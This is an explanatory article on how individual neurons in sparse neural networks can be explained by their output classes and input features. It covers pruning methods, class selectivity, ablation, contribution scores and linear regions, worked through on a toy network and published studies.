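# Explaining individual neurons in sparse neural networks by their output classes and input features

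## What is a sparse neural network, and what does it mean to explain part of it?

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple calculations. Each calculating element is called a neuron, and the strength of the connection between two neurons is called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. In an ordinary, dense network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and even a modest network has far too many connections to draw. In a sparse neural network, most of the possible connections have weight zero. These connections add nothing to any calculation, so a drawing can leave them out, and what remains is sometimes small enough for a person to trace from input to output.

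Most researchers took up sparsity for reasons other than interpretability, mainly to save memory and computing time. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) note that some early work on networks with tens to hundreds of parameters also reported better interpretability. They left open whether this holds for networks with millions of parameters, and the later evidence on pruning is mixed.

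### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has to sort inputs into three classes, A, B and C. Each input consists of four numbers, the input features x1 to x4, all between 0 and 1. The network has three neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 0.5)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 − x3)

The multipliers inside the brackets are weights, such as 2 and −1 for h1. The −0.5 in h2 is a bias, a constant that the neuron adds regardless of the input. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces the total inside the brackets with zero if it is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation.

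A second set of weights turns the activations into one score per class. These scores are the logits:

- A = 2h1 + h3
- B = 2h2 + h3
- C = 0.5

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the three results. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, and its output depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities.

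The network can have 12 weights between its four features and three neurons, and 9 between the neurons and its three classes, or 21 in total. Ten of these are nonzero. This makes the network barely sparse, and real examples are much sparser, but it is sparse enough to keep the arithmetic readable. All the weights from x4 are zero, so x4 cannot affect the prediction.

For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the weighted sum for h1 is 2 − 0, so h1 = 2. For h2 it is 0 + 0 − 0.5, which is negative, so h2 = 0. For h3 it is 1 − 0, so h3 = 1. The logits are A = 2·2 + 1 = 5, B = 2·0 + 1 = 1, and C = 0.5. Softmax gives A about 97% of the probability.

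If x1 changes to zero, the input becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). All three neurons then output zero, so A = 0 and B = 0, while C keeps its constant 0.5. C wins with a probability of only about 45%. A list of active neurons would be empty, so an explanation of why the network predicted C has to be about the neurons that did not activate.

### Sparse weights, sparse activations, few neurons

The word "sparse" has at least three uses in this literature. Weight sparsity is a fixed property of the network, whereas activation sparsity depends on the input. Hoefler and colleagues call the input-dependent kind "ephemeral". In the toy network, the ten weights are the same for every input, but all three activations are zero for (0, 0, 0, 1) and two of them are nonzero for (1, 0, 0, 1). Weight and activation sparsity can also differ a good deal within one layer. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient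 Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) pruned a small classifier of handwritten digits until its first layer had 8% of its weights left, and they report that 38% of that layer's activations were nonzero on average.

Sparsity is also different from having few neurons. Deleting whole neurons makes a network smaller, but what remains may still be fully dense. Frankle and Bau (2019) point out in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* that deleting single weights doesn't change the number of neurons. Some sparse networks are very wide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which they could add neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, so that each neuron had fewer connections. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also imposed mild activation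 sparsity, with 1 activation in 4 nonzero, so both the weights and the activations are sparse. They count mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any given input, as dense because nearly all of the weights are nonzero.

### How a network becomes sparse

The simplest method is magnitude pruning, which trains a dense network and then sets its smallest weights to zero. Han and colleagues removed every weight below a threshold based on the spread of weights in its layer, then trained the remaining weights further. On LeNet-300-100, a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, this cut the number of parameters from 267,000 to 22,000, while the error rate went from 1.64% to 1.59%. With this extra training, called recovery finetuning, the larger image network AlexNet could be pruned to about a tenth of its original connections before accuracy began to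 drop, compared with about a third without it. A neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections can also be removed.

Size is a crude measure of a weight's importance, because a small weight on a neuron with large activations can matter more than a large weight on a neuron that is nearly always at zero. Older methods used second derivatives of the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) to estimate the effect of deleting each weight, but this took more computation. Still, the surviving weights in the digit classifier make sense. They cluster on the pixels at the centre of the image, where the digits are. Pruning removed most of the connections from the edge pixels, which are in much the same position as x4.

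The lottery-ticket procedure adds a step in which the weights left after pruning are reset to their starting values. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) train a randomly initialized network, prune its smallest weights, reset each remaining weight to its value before training, and train the reduced network again. They usually repeat this over several rounds, because pruning gradually produces smaller working networks than pruning all at once. A version of LeNet-300-100 with 21% of its weights reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) 38% earlier than the full network did. With the same connections but new random starting values, the reduced network took about 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss as it did with the original values, and was half a percentage point less accurate. The pattern of connections alone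 therefore does not explain the result.

Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, recount that for larger networks, later researchers had to rewind the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. Maene and colleagues found that a more stable training method made resetting to the initial values work again, but they also concluded that finding the ticket required training the dense network first.

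Frankle and Bau observe that resetting a network gives it much more room to learn new representations than a short finetuning run at a low learning rate does. A neuron in the retrained network may not do what the neuron in the same position did in the dense network, so any explanation of it has to come from the retrained network.

A third approach builds the pressure towards zero into training itself. *Penalised* training minimises a sum of the form loss + λ × penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. What the penalty measures makes a large difference:

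- The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. It shrinks them, but according to *Learning Sparse Neural Networks via ℓ0 and Tℓ1* (2019) it does not reduce the number of redundant ones.
- The L1 penalty adds up their absolute sizes. Han and colleagues found that it moves more weights close to zero and so gives better accuracy straight after pruning, though L2 did better once they had retrained.
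- The L0 penalty simply counts the nonzero weights. That is the quantity one actually wants to reduce, but a count moves in jumps, and gradient-based training needs something that changes smoothly.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, avoided jumps in the penalised loss by using random gates to determine which weights become zero. For suitable gates, the *expected* penalised loss changes smoothly, so training can adjust the gates together with the weights. Gao and colleagues used a more direct method without a penalty. They started from a dense network and, after each training update, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept.

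### Roles, ablations and circuits

A neuron's class role describes which output classes it raises or lowers, and by how much. Its input role describes which input features change its activation, and in which direction. In the toy network, h2's input role is that raising x2 or x3 raises its activation once their sum exceeds 0.5. Its class role is that each unit of activation adds 2 to the logit of B. A path is a chain of nonzero weights, such as x2 → h2 → B.

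To test whether a neuron matters in the way someone claims, researchers usually ablate it, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, and look at what changes. The choice of replacement can affect how important the neuron appears. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), setting h1 to zero lowers A from 5 to 1, level with B, so h1 looks decisive. If all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average activation of h1 is 7/12. Using that value instead lowers A only to about 2.2, which is still clearly the highest output, so h1 looks helpful but not decisive.

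A circuit is a small set of neurons or connections that reproduces a chosen behaviour of the network when the rest is ablated. Gao and colleagues search for the smallest set that keeps the loss on a task at or below a target, with everything outside the set frozen at its average value. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, also requires that deleting the circuit should make the model fail. A circuit only has to reproduce the behaviour within some tolerance. In the toy network, suppose we keep only h1, set the other two neurons to zero, and use inputs where x2 and x3 are both zero. The reduced network then ranks A above C when x1 is above 0.125, while the full network does so when x1 is above 0.1. h1 is a circuit for this behaviour only if that difference is within the tolerance.

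These definitions are easiest to apply when a neuron does one thing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so no single short description fits it. OpenAI describes most neurons in dense networks as seeming to perform many distinct functions, and that is a large part of why anyone bothers to train sparse ones. (A neuron that raises two classes, as h3 does, is not polysemantic for that reason alone. It may be detecting one thing that happens to be relevant to both.)

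Sparse connections also suggest which parts of a network to explain. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, consider a dense network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output. Its 336 connections have about 10^101 possible subsets that might form a meaningful part. Nobody would search through them blindly, so the number proves little. They observe, more persuasively, that a neuron connected to only 3 of the 16 neurons in the next layer already marks out a candidate part, whereas a dense network has no such boundaries.

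### What "partial" means

Neither "explainability" nor "partial explainability" has a settled definition. In *Scalable Partial Explainability in Neural Networks via Flexible Activation Functions*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2020) use "partial explainability" for a network in which each neuron has its own adjustable curve instead of a fixed function like ReLU, and a person can plot every curve. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) applies the term to text and visual explanations, and to simplified surrogate models that stand in for the original. Merry and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's structure, or of the variation in its output, someone has explained, but they caution against relying on such figures because it is hard to know in advance which share is the important one.

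A surrogate can sound convincing and still lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes what the original network computes. For sparse networks, it is therefore more useful to define partial explainability more narrowly, as the condition in which some neurons or steps have a stated and checked role and the rest do not. The definition has to include checking, and Merry and colleagues likewise pair every claim about a part of a model with evidence that the claim is true of the model.

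Even this definition covers three situations that are easy to confuse. In one, only some neurons have roles. The natural measure is the number of neurons explained, but this can make the explanation seem better than it is, because someone can know what each part does without knowing how the parts combine. Merry and colleagues give the example of a linear regression with 10,000 features. Every coefficient has a clear meaning, and it is true that "they all add up", but this explains nothing to most audiences.

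*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) makes only the final decision layer of a network sparse. A person can then see which few internal features lead to a given class, but the layers that compute those features are unchanged, and working out what a feature stands for takes a separate method.

A role may also hold for some inputs and fail for others. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their models, trained on Python code, decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. When they checked the components of that circuit on the full range of training text, only some kept a single meaning. So "detects quotation marks" can be a correct description of a neuron on the task where it was studied but incomplete elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from this problem in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear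 Interpretable*. They ablate a single weight without first choosing a task, find the passages where the model's predictions change most, and look for a short description of those passages that also holds on other text. They acknowledge that this description covers *when* a weight matters but doesn't fully explain what it does.

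## How can a neuron be tied to output classes?

There are four usual ways to work out a neuron's class role: read its outgoing weights, compare its average activation across classes, remove it and see which classes lose accuracy, or multiply its activation by its effect on each logit. These methods measure different things and can give different results for the same neuron.

Researchers ran most of the experiments between 2017 and 2023, largely on dense image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Only the work on contribution scores is recent. The definitions don't depend on how many weights are zero, so they also apply to sparse networks, but the published numbers may not.

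### Outgoing weights

A neuron in the last hidden layer connects directly to the logits, so its outgoing weights give a first description of its class role. In the toy network, h1 has outgoing weights (2, 0, 0) to classes A, B and C, so each unit of its activation adds 2 to A's logit and nothing to the others.

This needs a correction. Softmax ignores a shift common to all logits, so any part of a neuron's effect that all classes share has no influence on the prediction. Subtracting the average outgoing weight takes that part out:

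centred weight to class k = w_k − (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K) / K

Here w_k is the neuron's weight to class k, and K is the number of classes. For h3 the weights are (1, 1, 0) and their average is 2/3, so the centred weights are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). The centred weight for C is the largest in magnitude, and it is negative. h3 acts mainly against C, even though it has no connection to C, because it raises the scores of the other two classes. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), setting h3 to zero raises C's probability from about 1.1% to 2.9% and barely changes B's.

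This is easy to miss in a drawing of a sparse network, where a missing line looks like a missing effect. How much the missing connections matter depends on the number of classes and how many of them the neuron connects to. With 1,000 classes, a neuron with a single outgoing weight of 1 has centred weights of 0.999 for that class and −0.001 for each of the others, so the original weights can be read as they are. But a neuron with a weight of 1 to every class except one acts almost entirely against the class it doesn't connect to.

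Outgoing weights also don't show how active a neuron is. Halving h1's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weight would leave the network's outputs the same for every input, but the weight to A would become 4. Comparing two neurons by their outgoing weights therefore only makes sense after multiplying each weight by the neuron's typical activation. Neurons in earlier layers have no direct weights to the output classes, so their effect has to be traced through the layers in between.

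*An interpretation of the final fully connected layer* (Siddhartha, 2022) starts from a class instead of a neuron. The method splits the class's final-layer weights by sign, then splits again, to isolate the neurons that should matter most for and against the class. In one example, the heat map for the positive group highlights a poncho and the one for the negative group highlights a face. The evidence is weak because the preprint shows only a few images and no ablations. The method also uses uncentred weights, whose signs can be misleading. For example, a neuron that adds 1 to one class's score and 2 to all the others has a positive weight for the first class but makes that class less likely.

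### Class selectivity

Class selectivity starts from the other end, with the inputs that make a neuron respond. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. They ran a test set through the network and averaged the neuron's activation separately for each class. The index compares the highest of these averages, μ_max, with the mean over the remaining classes, μ_rest:

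selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If a neuron averages 0.8 for its preferred class and 0.2 for the others, its selectivity is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. ReLU activations are never negative, so selectivity ranges from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, over an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. Morcos and colleagues averaged over the grid and treated the filter as one neuron.

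Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score. The score can also be low for a neuron that is very informative about a single class. Suppose there are ten classes, and a neuron outputs 0.5 for every image in nine of them and zero for every image in the tenth. An output of zero identifies the tenth class perfectly, but the neuron's selectivity is only about 0.06. The researchers therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which also picks up information about several classes, and the results were similar. But batch normalization, a routine rescaling of activations during training, lowered selectivity in their networks and raised mutual information.

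A more basic limitation is that the formula contains no outgoing weights. For example, the toy network correctly classifies a test set of three inputs: (1, 0, 0, 1) from class A, (0, 1, 1, 1) from class B and (0, 0, 0, 1) from class C. Each neuron is active for exactly one input, so all three neurons have a selectivity of 1, and h3's preferred class is A. By this index, h3 is a perfect detector of A, although its outgoing weights favour A and B equally. Removing all its outgoing connections would leave its selectivity at 1.

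Published values are also hard to compare because the definition of the index varies. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the top class with the average over all classes, including the top one. For class averages of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, this gives 0.33, while the original index gives 0.6. With three classes and no negative activations, this version can't go above 0.5.

In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) counted how often each neuron was active instead of averaging how strongly it was active. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with one hidden layer of 600 neurons, and called a neuron "digit associated" if it was active at least twice as often for one digit as for any other. Ordinary training produced 104 such neurons (17%). Training with label noise, where each step had a 10% chance of replacing the correct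 label with a random one, produced 222 (37%).

The same training also made the activations sparser, with about 6% of the neurons active for a typical input, compared with 25% without the noise. This is activation sparsity, since no weights were removed. The definition used to count the 222 neurons is fairly lenient. It sets no minimum number of activations, so a neuron that almost never fires can qualify, and it doesn't require the neuron to have any particular effect on the logits. The 222 neurons each have a preferred digit, but their role in classifying that digit hasn't been checked.

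### Ablation by class

On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), ablating h1 left A level with B. Setting h3 to zero instead gives A = 4, B = 0 and C = 0.5, and A still wins easily. Over a whole test set, one repeats this for every input and compares accuracies class by class:

drop for class c = accuracy on class c with the neuron − accuracy on class c without it

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, used both the overall and the class-by-class version. Their classification accuracy reduction (CAR) is the loss in overall accuracy when a filter is removed. They pruned the network by repeatedly deleting the filter with the lowest CAR. In the second layer of AlexNet, they could delete 102 of 256 filters before accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. Of the first 20 filters deleted from that layer, 14 responded to colour, as did 17 of the first 20 deleted from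 the first layer. They concluded that shape often matters more than colour for recognizing objects.

To find class roles, Abbasi-Asl and Yu computed CAR separately for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then described each filter by the classes whose accuracy fell most and least when it was removed. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer mattered most for classes such as steel arch bridges and soup bowls, and least for classes such as mailbags and altars. The image patches that activated it most strongly showed smooth elliptical curves, which fits the shapes of arch bridges and bowls. A second filter mattered for classes with insect or bird heads, and a third for long, thin objects such as oboes and banjos. The match between what activates each filter and which classes depend on it is good evidence for these three roles. But the three filters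 were picked from among the most important in the layer, so they are weak evidence of how many filters have such a clear role.

Removing a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) studied a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Removing one neuron that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

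In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. Selection may explain part of this, since the largest of 365 drops will tend to look big even when most of them are noise, and each class had only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons in groups, and those results are harder to explain by selection. Removing the five neurons that mattered most for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing neurons at random made almost no difference.

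A class drop can be negative, meaning that the network does better on that class without the neuron. In principle, a negative drop would show that the neuron works against the class. But Zhou and colleagues found that these classes improved only slightly and had no meaningful connection to what the neuron detected. Their ablations were therefore much better at finding the classes a neuron supports than the ones it opposes.

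The choice of replacement value matters here too, and neither zero nor the average is neutral in general. In the toy network, replacing h1 with its average did less damage than replacing it with zero. Morcos and colleagues found the reverse in their networks, so they used zero throughout.

### Contribution scores

A contribution score combines what the neuron did on a particular input with what the rest of the network makes of it:

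contribution to class k = (gradient of logit k with respect to the activation) × (activation − average activation)

The gradient is the change in the logit per unit of activation. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, it equals the outgoing weight, which is 2 from h1 to A. On (1, 0, 0, 1), h1 has an activation of 2 and an average of 7/12, so its contribution to A is 2 × (2 − 7/12), or about 2.83. Replacing h1 with its average lowers A's logit by exactly this amount. In earlier layers the match is only approximate, because a large change in one neuron can switch later neurons on or off.

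Subtracting the average also gives inactive neurons a score. If all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, h2 averages about 0.52. On (1, 0, 0, 1) it outputs zero, so its contribution to B is 2 × (0 − 0.52), or about −1.04. The same calculation explains why the network predicts C on (0, 0, 0, 1), where all three neurons are inactive. On average the logits are about 1.33 for A, 1.21 for B and 0.5 for C. With no active neurons, the logits for A and B drop to zero, while C keeps its constant 0.5 and is the highest. Without the subtraction, every neuron would score zero on this input, and the scores would not explain the prediction.

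Many researchers leave the average out. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal interpretation of neural network computations with contribution decomposition*, describe activation times gradient as one option but find it prone to noise. Their standard method is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over steps between a baseline and the actual input. They applied Integrated Gradients to ResNet-50, a dense 50-layer image classifier, and computed how much each channel (the output of one filter) contributed to the highest logit for 50,000 ImageNet pictures. A related score, conductance, traces a neuron's effect back to the input features.

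In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Many channels respond to an image but contribute little to the decision. Contributions can also be negative, unlike ReLU activations, so they can reveal a highly active channel that lowers the winning logit. In the early layers, channels that made large positive contributions at some places in an image tended to make large negative ones at others. This tendency weakened in later layers.

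Next, Melander and colleagues looked for groups of channels that contribute together. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the contributions from a small number of recurring patterns, which they call modes. Although the autoencoder never received the class labels, its modes matched ImageNet classes better than single channels or modes built from activations did, especially in the intermediate layers.

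Two kinds of test checked the modes, one removing channels and the other keeping only those channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the chosen channels produced a network that could recognize the target class and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer removals with modes based on contributions than with modes based on activations.

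This is better evidence than a correlation between a neuron and a label, though it supports a role for a *group* of channels. The modes also use only the positive contributions, so they leave out whatever lowers the winning class's logit. And since the target is a single logit, a channel that raised every logit equally would get a positive score even though it didn't affect the prediction. Contribution scores need the same centring as outgoing weights to describe a class role.

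### Why the measures disagree

The toy network shows how much the answers can differ. The table gives the results for the input (1, 0, 0, 1), with contributions measured relative to the averages over all inputs.

| Neuron | Centred weights to A, B, C | Effect of setting it to zero | Contribution to A, B, C before centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.33, −0.67, −0.67 | A drops level with B | 2.83, 0, 0 |
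| h2 | −0.67, 1.33, −0.67 | None | 0, −1.04, 0 |
| h3 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 | A still wins, C overtakes B | 0.83, 0.83, 0 |

The three measures in the table give different results for h2, which is inactive on this input, but all three are correct. Its weights tie it to B because it would support B if it were active. Ablation shows no effect because setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. Its contribution counts against B because contribution compares its current activation with its usual level. The table omits selectivity, which is an average over a test set and has no value for a single input.

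Accuracy adds another source of disagreement, because it changes only when the highest-scoring class changes. h3 adds one point to A's lead over C, but A still scores highest without it, so removing h3 doesn't change accuracy on this input. In a larger network, other neurons may also compensate for the missing one, and an ablation then understates what the neuron normally does.

For a sparse network, it seems sensible to start with the centred weights, since there are few of them and they take almost no computation, and then use contributions to find the inputs on which the neuron has an effect. Ablation by class can then test the resulting claim. Unlike these methods, selectivity measures the neuron's response rather than its effect. It would still be a useful shortcut if selective neurons were reliably important.

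### Is a selective neuron an important one?

Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons one at a time and comparing the damage to the network with each neuron's selectivity. The rank correlation was close to zero (0.095) in a digit classifier. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so the more selective filters tended to matter less.

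Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for overall accuracy, but the reverse for the class that each neuron's removal hurt most, where removing a more selective neuron caused a larger drop. The two results are compatible because removing a neuron that serves one class out of hundreds can greatly reduce accuracy on that class while barely changing overall accuracy.

Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective neurons in the first place, because it removes them from a network that has already learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimised

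loss − α × average selectivity

so that a negative α discouraged selective neurons and a positive α encouraged them. The average covered every convolutional layer but left out the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything.

Their main test used ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They trained 20 networks at each setting. With α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from its level under ordinary training. Accuracy declined increasingly only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a similar 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while changing accuracy by only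 2%.

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. At α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped, most neurons were still active for at least 80% of inputs. The penalty had therefore not simply made most neurons silent for nearly all inputs, which is an easy way to get a high selectivity index.

A network could also reduce the penalty on selectivity by spreading a class preference over several neurons, so that no single neuron shows it. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest possible selectivity. This upper limit also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Close to the output, then, combinations of neurons may still have carried the class information even when single neurons no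 longer showed it.

These experiments show that a network can work as well or better with much less selectivity, so a neuron's high selectivity index is not evidence that the network depends on it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that studying the selectivity of single neurons may even be a "red herring" for understanding how a network functions. Meta AI (2020), in a plain-language account of the experiments, asks whether selectivity helps a network function or is only a by-product. It reports that less selective networks handled blur and noise better but were easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

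I would be wrong to read this as showing that selective neurons do nothing.

The penalised networks were trained to work without such neurons, but an explanation has to fit the network it describes. In Zhou and colleagues' classifier, the bed neuron clearly mattered for bedrooms. The same caution applies to studies that use the index to judge pruned networks, including vision transformers, because a rise in selectivity shows that neurons respond more selectively to certain classes, but not whether the network relies on those neurons.

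The importance of class selectivity also depends on the layer and the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell within a few more passes in the early and intermediate layers. Suppressing selectivity in those layers from the start lowered accuracy for as long as the penalty was applied, but suppressing it equally strongly from the second pass onwards had very little effect. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons left in these layers after training are mostly remnants of a phase when they were useful.

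In the last group of layers, by contrast, selectivity stayed high throughout training, and removing the most selective channels from the finished network did more damage than removing random ones. The reverse was true in the earlier layers. A high selectivity index is therefore a more promising sign near the output, where the outgoing weights are also easiest to read.

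## How can a neuron be tied to input features?

A neuron's input role is easiest to read in the first hidden layer, at the opposite end of the network from where class roles are easiest to read. The incoming weights there connect directly to the input features, so while a neuron is active, those weights are its input role.

### Reading the first layer

In the toy network, h1 has incoming weights (2, −1, 0, 0). While h1 is active, raising x1 by 0.1 raises its activation by 0.2, raising x2 by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, and changing x3 or x4 has no effect. A bar chart of the weights, with one bar per feature, shows these effects. If the features are pixels, it makes more sense to arrange the weights as an image. A first-layer neuron in a classifier of 28 × 28 digit images has up to 784 incoming weights, and colouring each pixel by its weight (for example, red for positive and blue for negative) shows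 the pattern the neuron responds to.

Such pictures have two common problems. First, as with outgoing weights, sizes are comparable only after scaling, here by the typical spread of each feature. A weight of 0.01 per year of age contributes 0.4 over forty years, which is more than a weight of 0.3 on a yes-or-no feature can contribute. Second, a pixel that is zero in every training image gives its weights no training signal. In a dense network these weights stay at their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them, and they show up as noise around the edge of the picture. Pruning tends to remove them, which makes the weight images of a pruned digit classifier cleaner.

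The method stops working in the second layer because the incoming weights there come from other neurons. A weight of 3 from a first-layer neuron can't be interpreted in terms of pixels without knowing how that neuron depends on them. A few designs, such as input-skip Bayesian networks, partly avoid the problem by also connecting input features directly to later layers. Many researchers instead collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but this shows only the top of the neuron's range. A more direct solution is to trace the weights back through the earlier layers to the input features.

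### Path sums and linear regions

To follow the weights back, multiply the weights along each path and add up the products:

path sum from feature i to class k = Σ over all paths from i to k of (product of the weights on the path)

Two paths lead from x3 to B. The path through h2 has the product 1 × 2 = 2, and the path through h3 has the product −1 × 1 = −1, so the path sum is 1. If the paths end at a hidden neuron instead of a class, the path sum gives an input role for that neuron, however deep it is.

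For the input (0, 1, 1, 0), though, this answer is wrong. The weighted sum for h3 is 0 − 1, so h3 is off and small changes in x3 don't pass through it. They affect B only through h2, and the true effect of x3 on B is 2 per unit. The error is worse for (1, 0, 0, 1), where h3 is on and h2 is off. A small increase in x3 then lowers B, so the path sum has the wrong sign.

The correction is to count a path only if every neuron on it is active. The result depends on the input:

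| Active neurons | Effect of x3 on B, per unit |
|---|---|
| h2 and h3 | 1 |
| h2 but not h3 | 2 |
| h3 but not h2 | −1 |
| neither | 0 |

This corrected sum is exact. As long as no neuron switches on or off, each ReLU either passes its total unchanged or outputs zero, so each network output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Inputs with the same on/off pattern form a linear region. In the region that contains (0, 1, 1, 0), where only h2 is active, A = 0, B = 2x2 + 2x3 − 1 and C = 0.5.

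The formula can fail outside the region. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) has the same on/off pattern and gives B = 1. If x3 drops from 1 to 0, the formula predicts that B will fall by 2. B falls by only 1, because h2 switches off when x3 reaches 0.5, and below that x3 has no effect on B.

The toy network has three neurons and therefore eight possible patterns, all of which occur for inputs between 0 and 1. For larger networks, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that this number can grow exponentially with both the number of input features and the number of layers, and that listing every region is intractable. Finding the exact formula for one input takes little computation, but a large network can have too many regions for anyone to read a separate formula for each.

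### Path sums as images

*How and what to learn* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents weight pathway analysis, which turns path sums into pictures. For a chosen hidden neuron and output, the method takes each pixel and adds up the weight products of all paths from it through the neuron to the output. With one hidden layer, the result is the neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight to that output. A red pixel means that brightening it raises the class score through this neuron, so the picture combines the neuron's response to the input with its effect on the class. Adding the pictures of several neurons shows which input features they respond to as a group.

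Their networks were dense and used tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, instead of ReLU. Because tanh always rises, the effect of a single path has the same sign for every input. A sum over several paths can still have the wrong sign, because tanh flattens out more for some neurons than for others.

The clearest results come from artificial images of 100 × 100 pixels, each containing one circle on a dark background. A network with 200 hidden neurons learned to tell three such images apart. Feng and colleagues grouped the neurons by which image made them contribute most to a given output, then drew one picture per group. When the three circles didn't overlap, the picture for the first output's main group had positive values on the first circle and negative values everywhere else.

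In a second experiment, the circles were in the same place and differed only in brightness, with values of 1, 2 and 3. No single neuron can respond most strongly to the middle image, because its activation either rises or falls steadily with brightness. The network used two groups of neurons, one whose contribution switched from negative to positive between brightness 1 and 2, and another whose contribution switched from positive to negative between 2 and 3. The two contributions cancelled for the dimmest and brightest images and added up for the middle one.

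In the picture for the whole output, however, the weights of these two groups also nearly cancelled, and the remaining pattern came from other neurons. A picture of all the inputs that feed an output can therefore miss the mechanism that produces the answer. This seems to me a good reason to explain neurons, or groups of neurons, instead of linking features directly to classes.

For handwritten digits, Feng and colleagues show pictures only for whole outputs. In a network trained on one example of each digit, each picture shows the output's digit in positive values and the other nine merged into an area of negative values. They acknowledge that they can't tell from these pictures whether neurons cooperate as they did for the circles. The only evidence for readable groups of hidden neurons therefore comes from the circles.

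### Explanations from a single region

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use linear regions to explain individual decisions exactly. Their procedure records which neurons are active for an input and lists the inequalities that define its region. It then adds the conditions under which the predicted class scores higher than the others, and deletes every inequality that the rest imply.

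For the toy input (0, 1, 1, 0), the region is defined by 2x1 ≤ x2, x2 + x3 > 0.5 and x1 ≤ x3. Within it, B beats C when x2 + x3 > 0.75, which makes the 0.5 condition redundant, and B then beats A as well. The explanation is that the network predicts B because

- x2 + x3 > 0.75,
- 2x1 ≤ x2, and
- x1 ≤ x3.

Every input that meets these three conditions gets the same prediction, which is a much stronger guarantee than a heat map offers.

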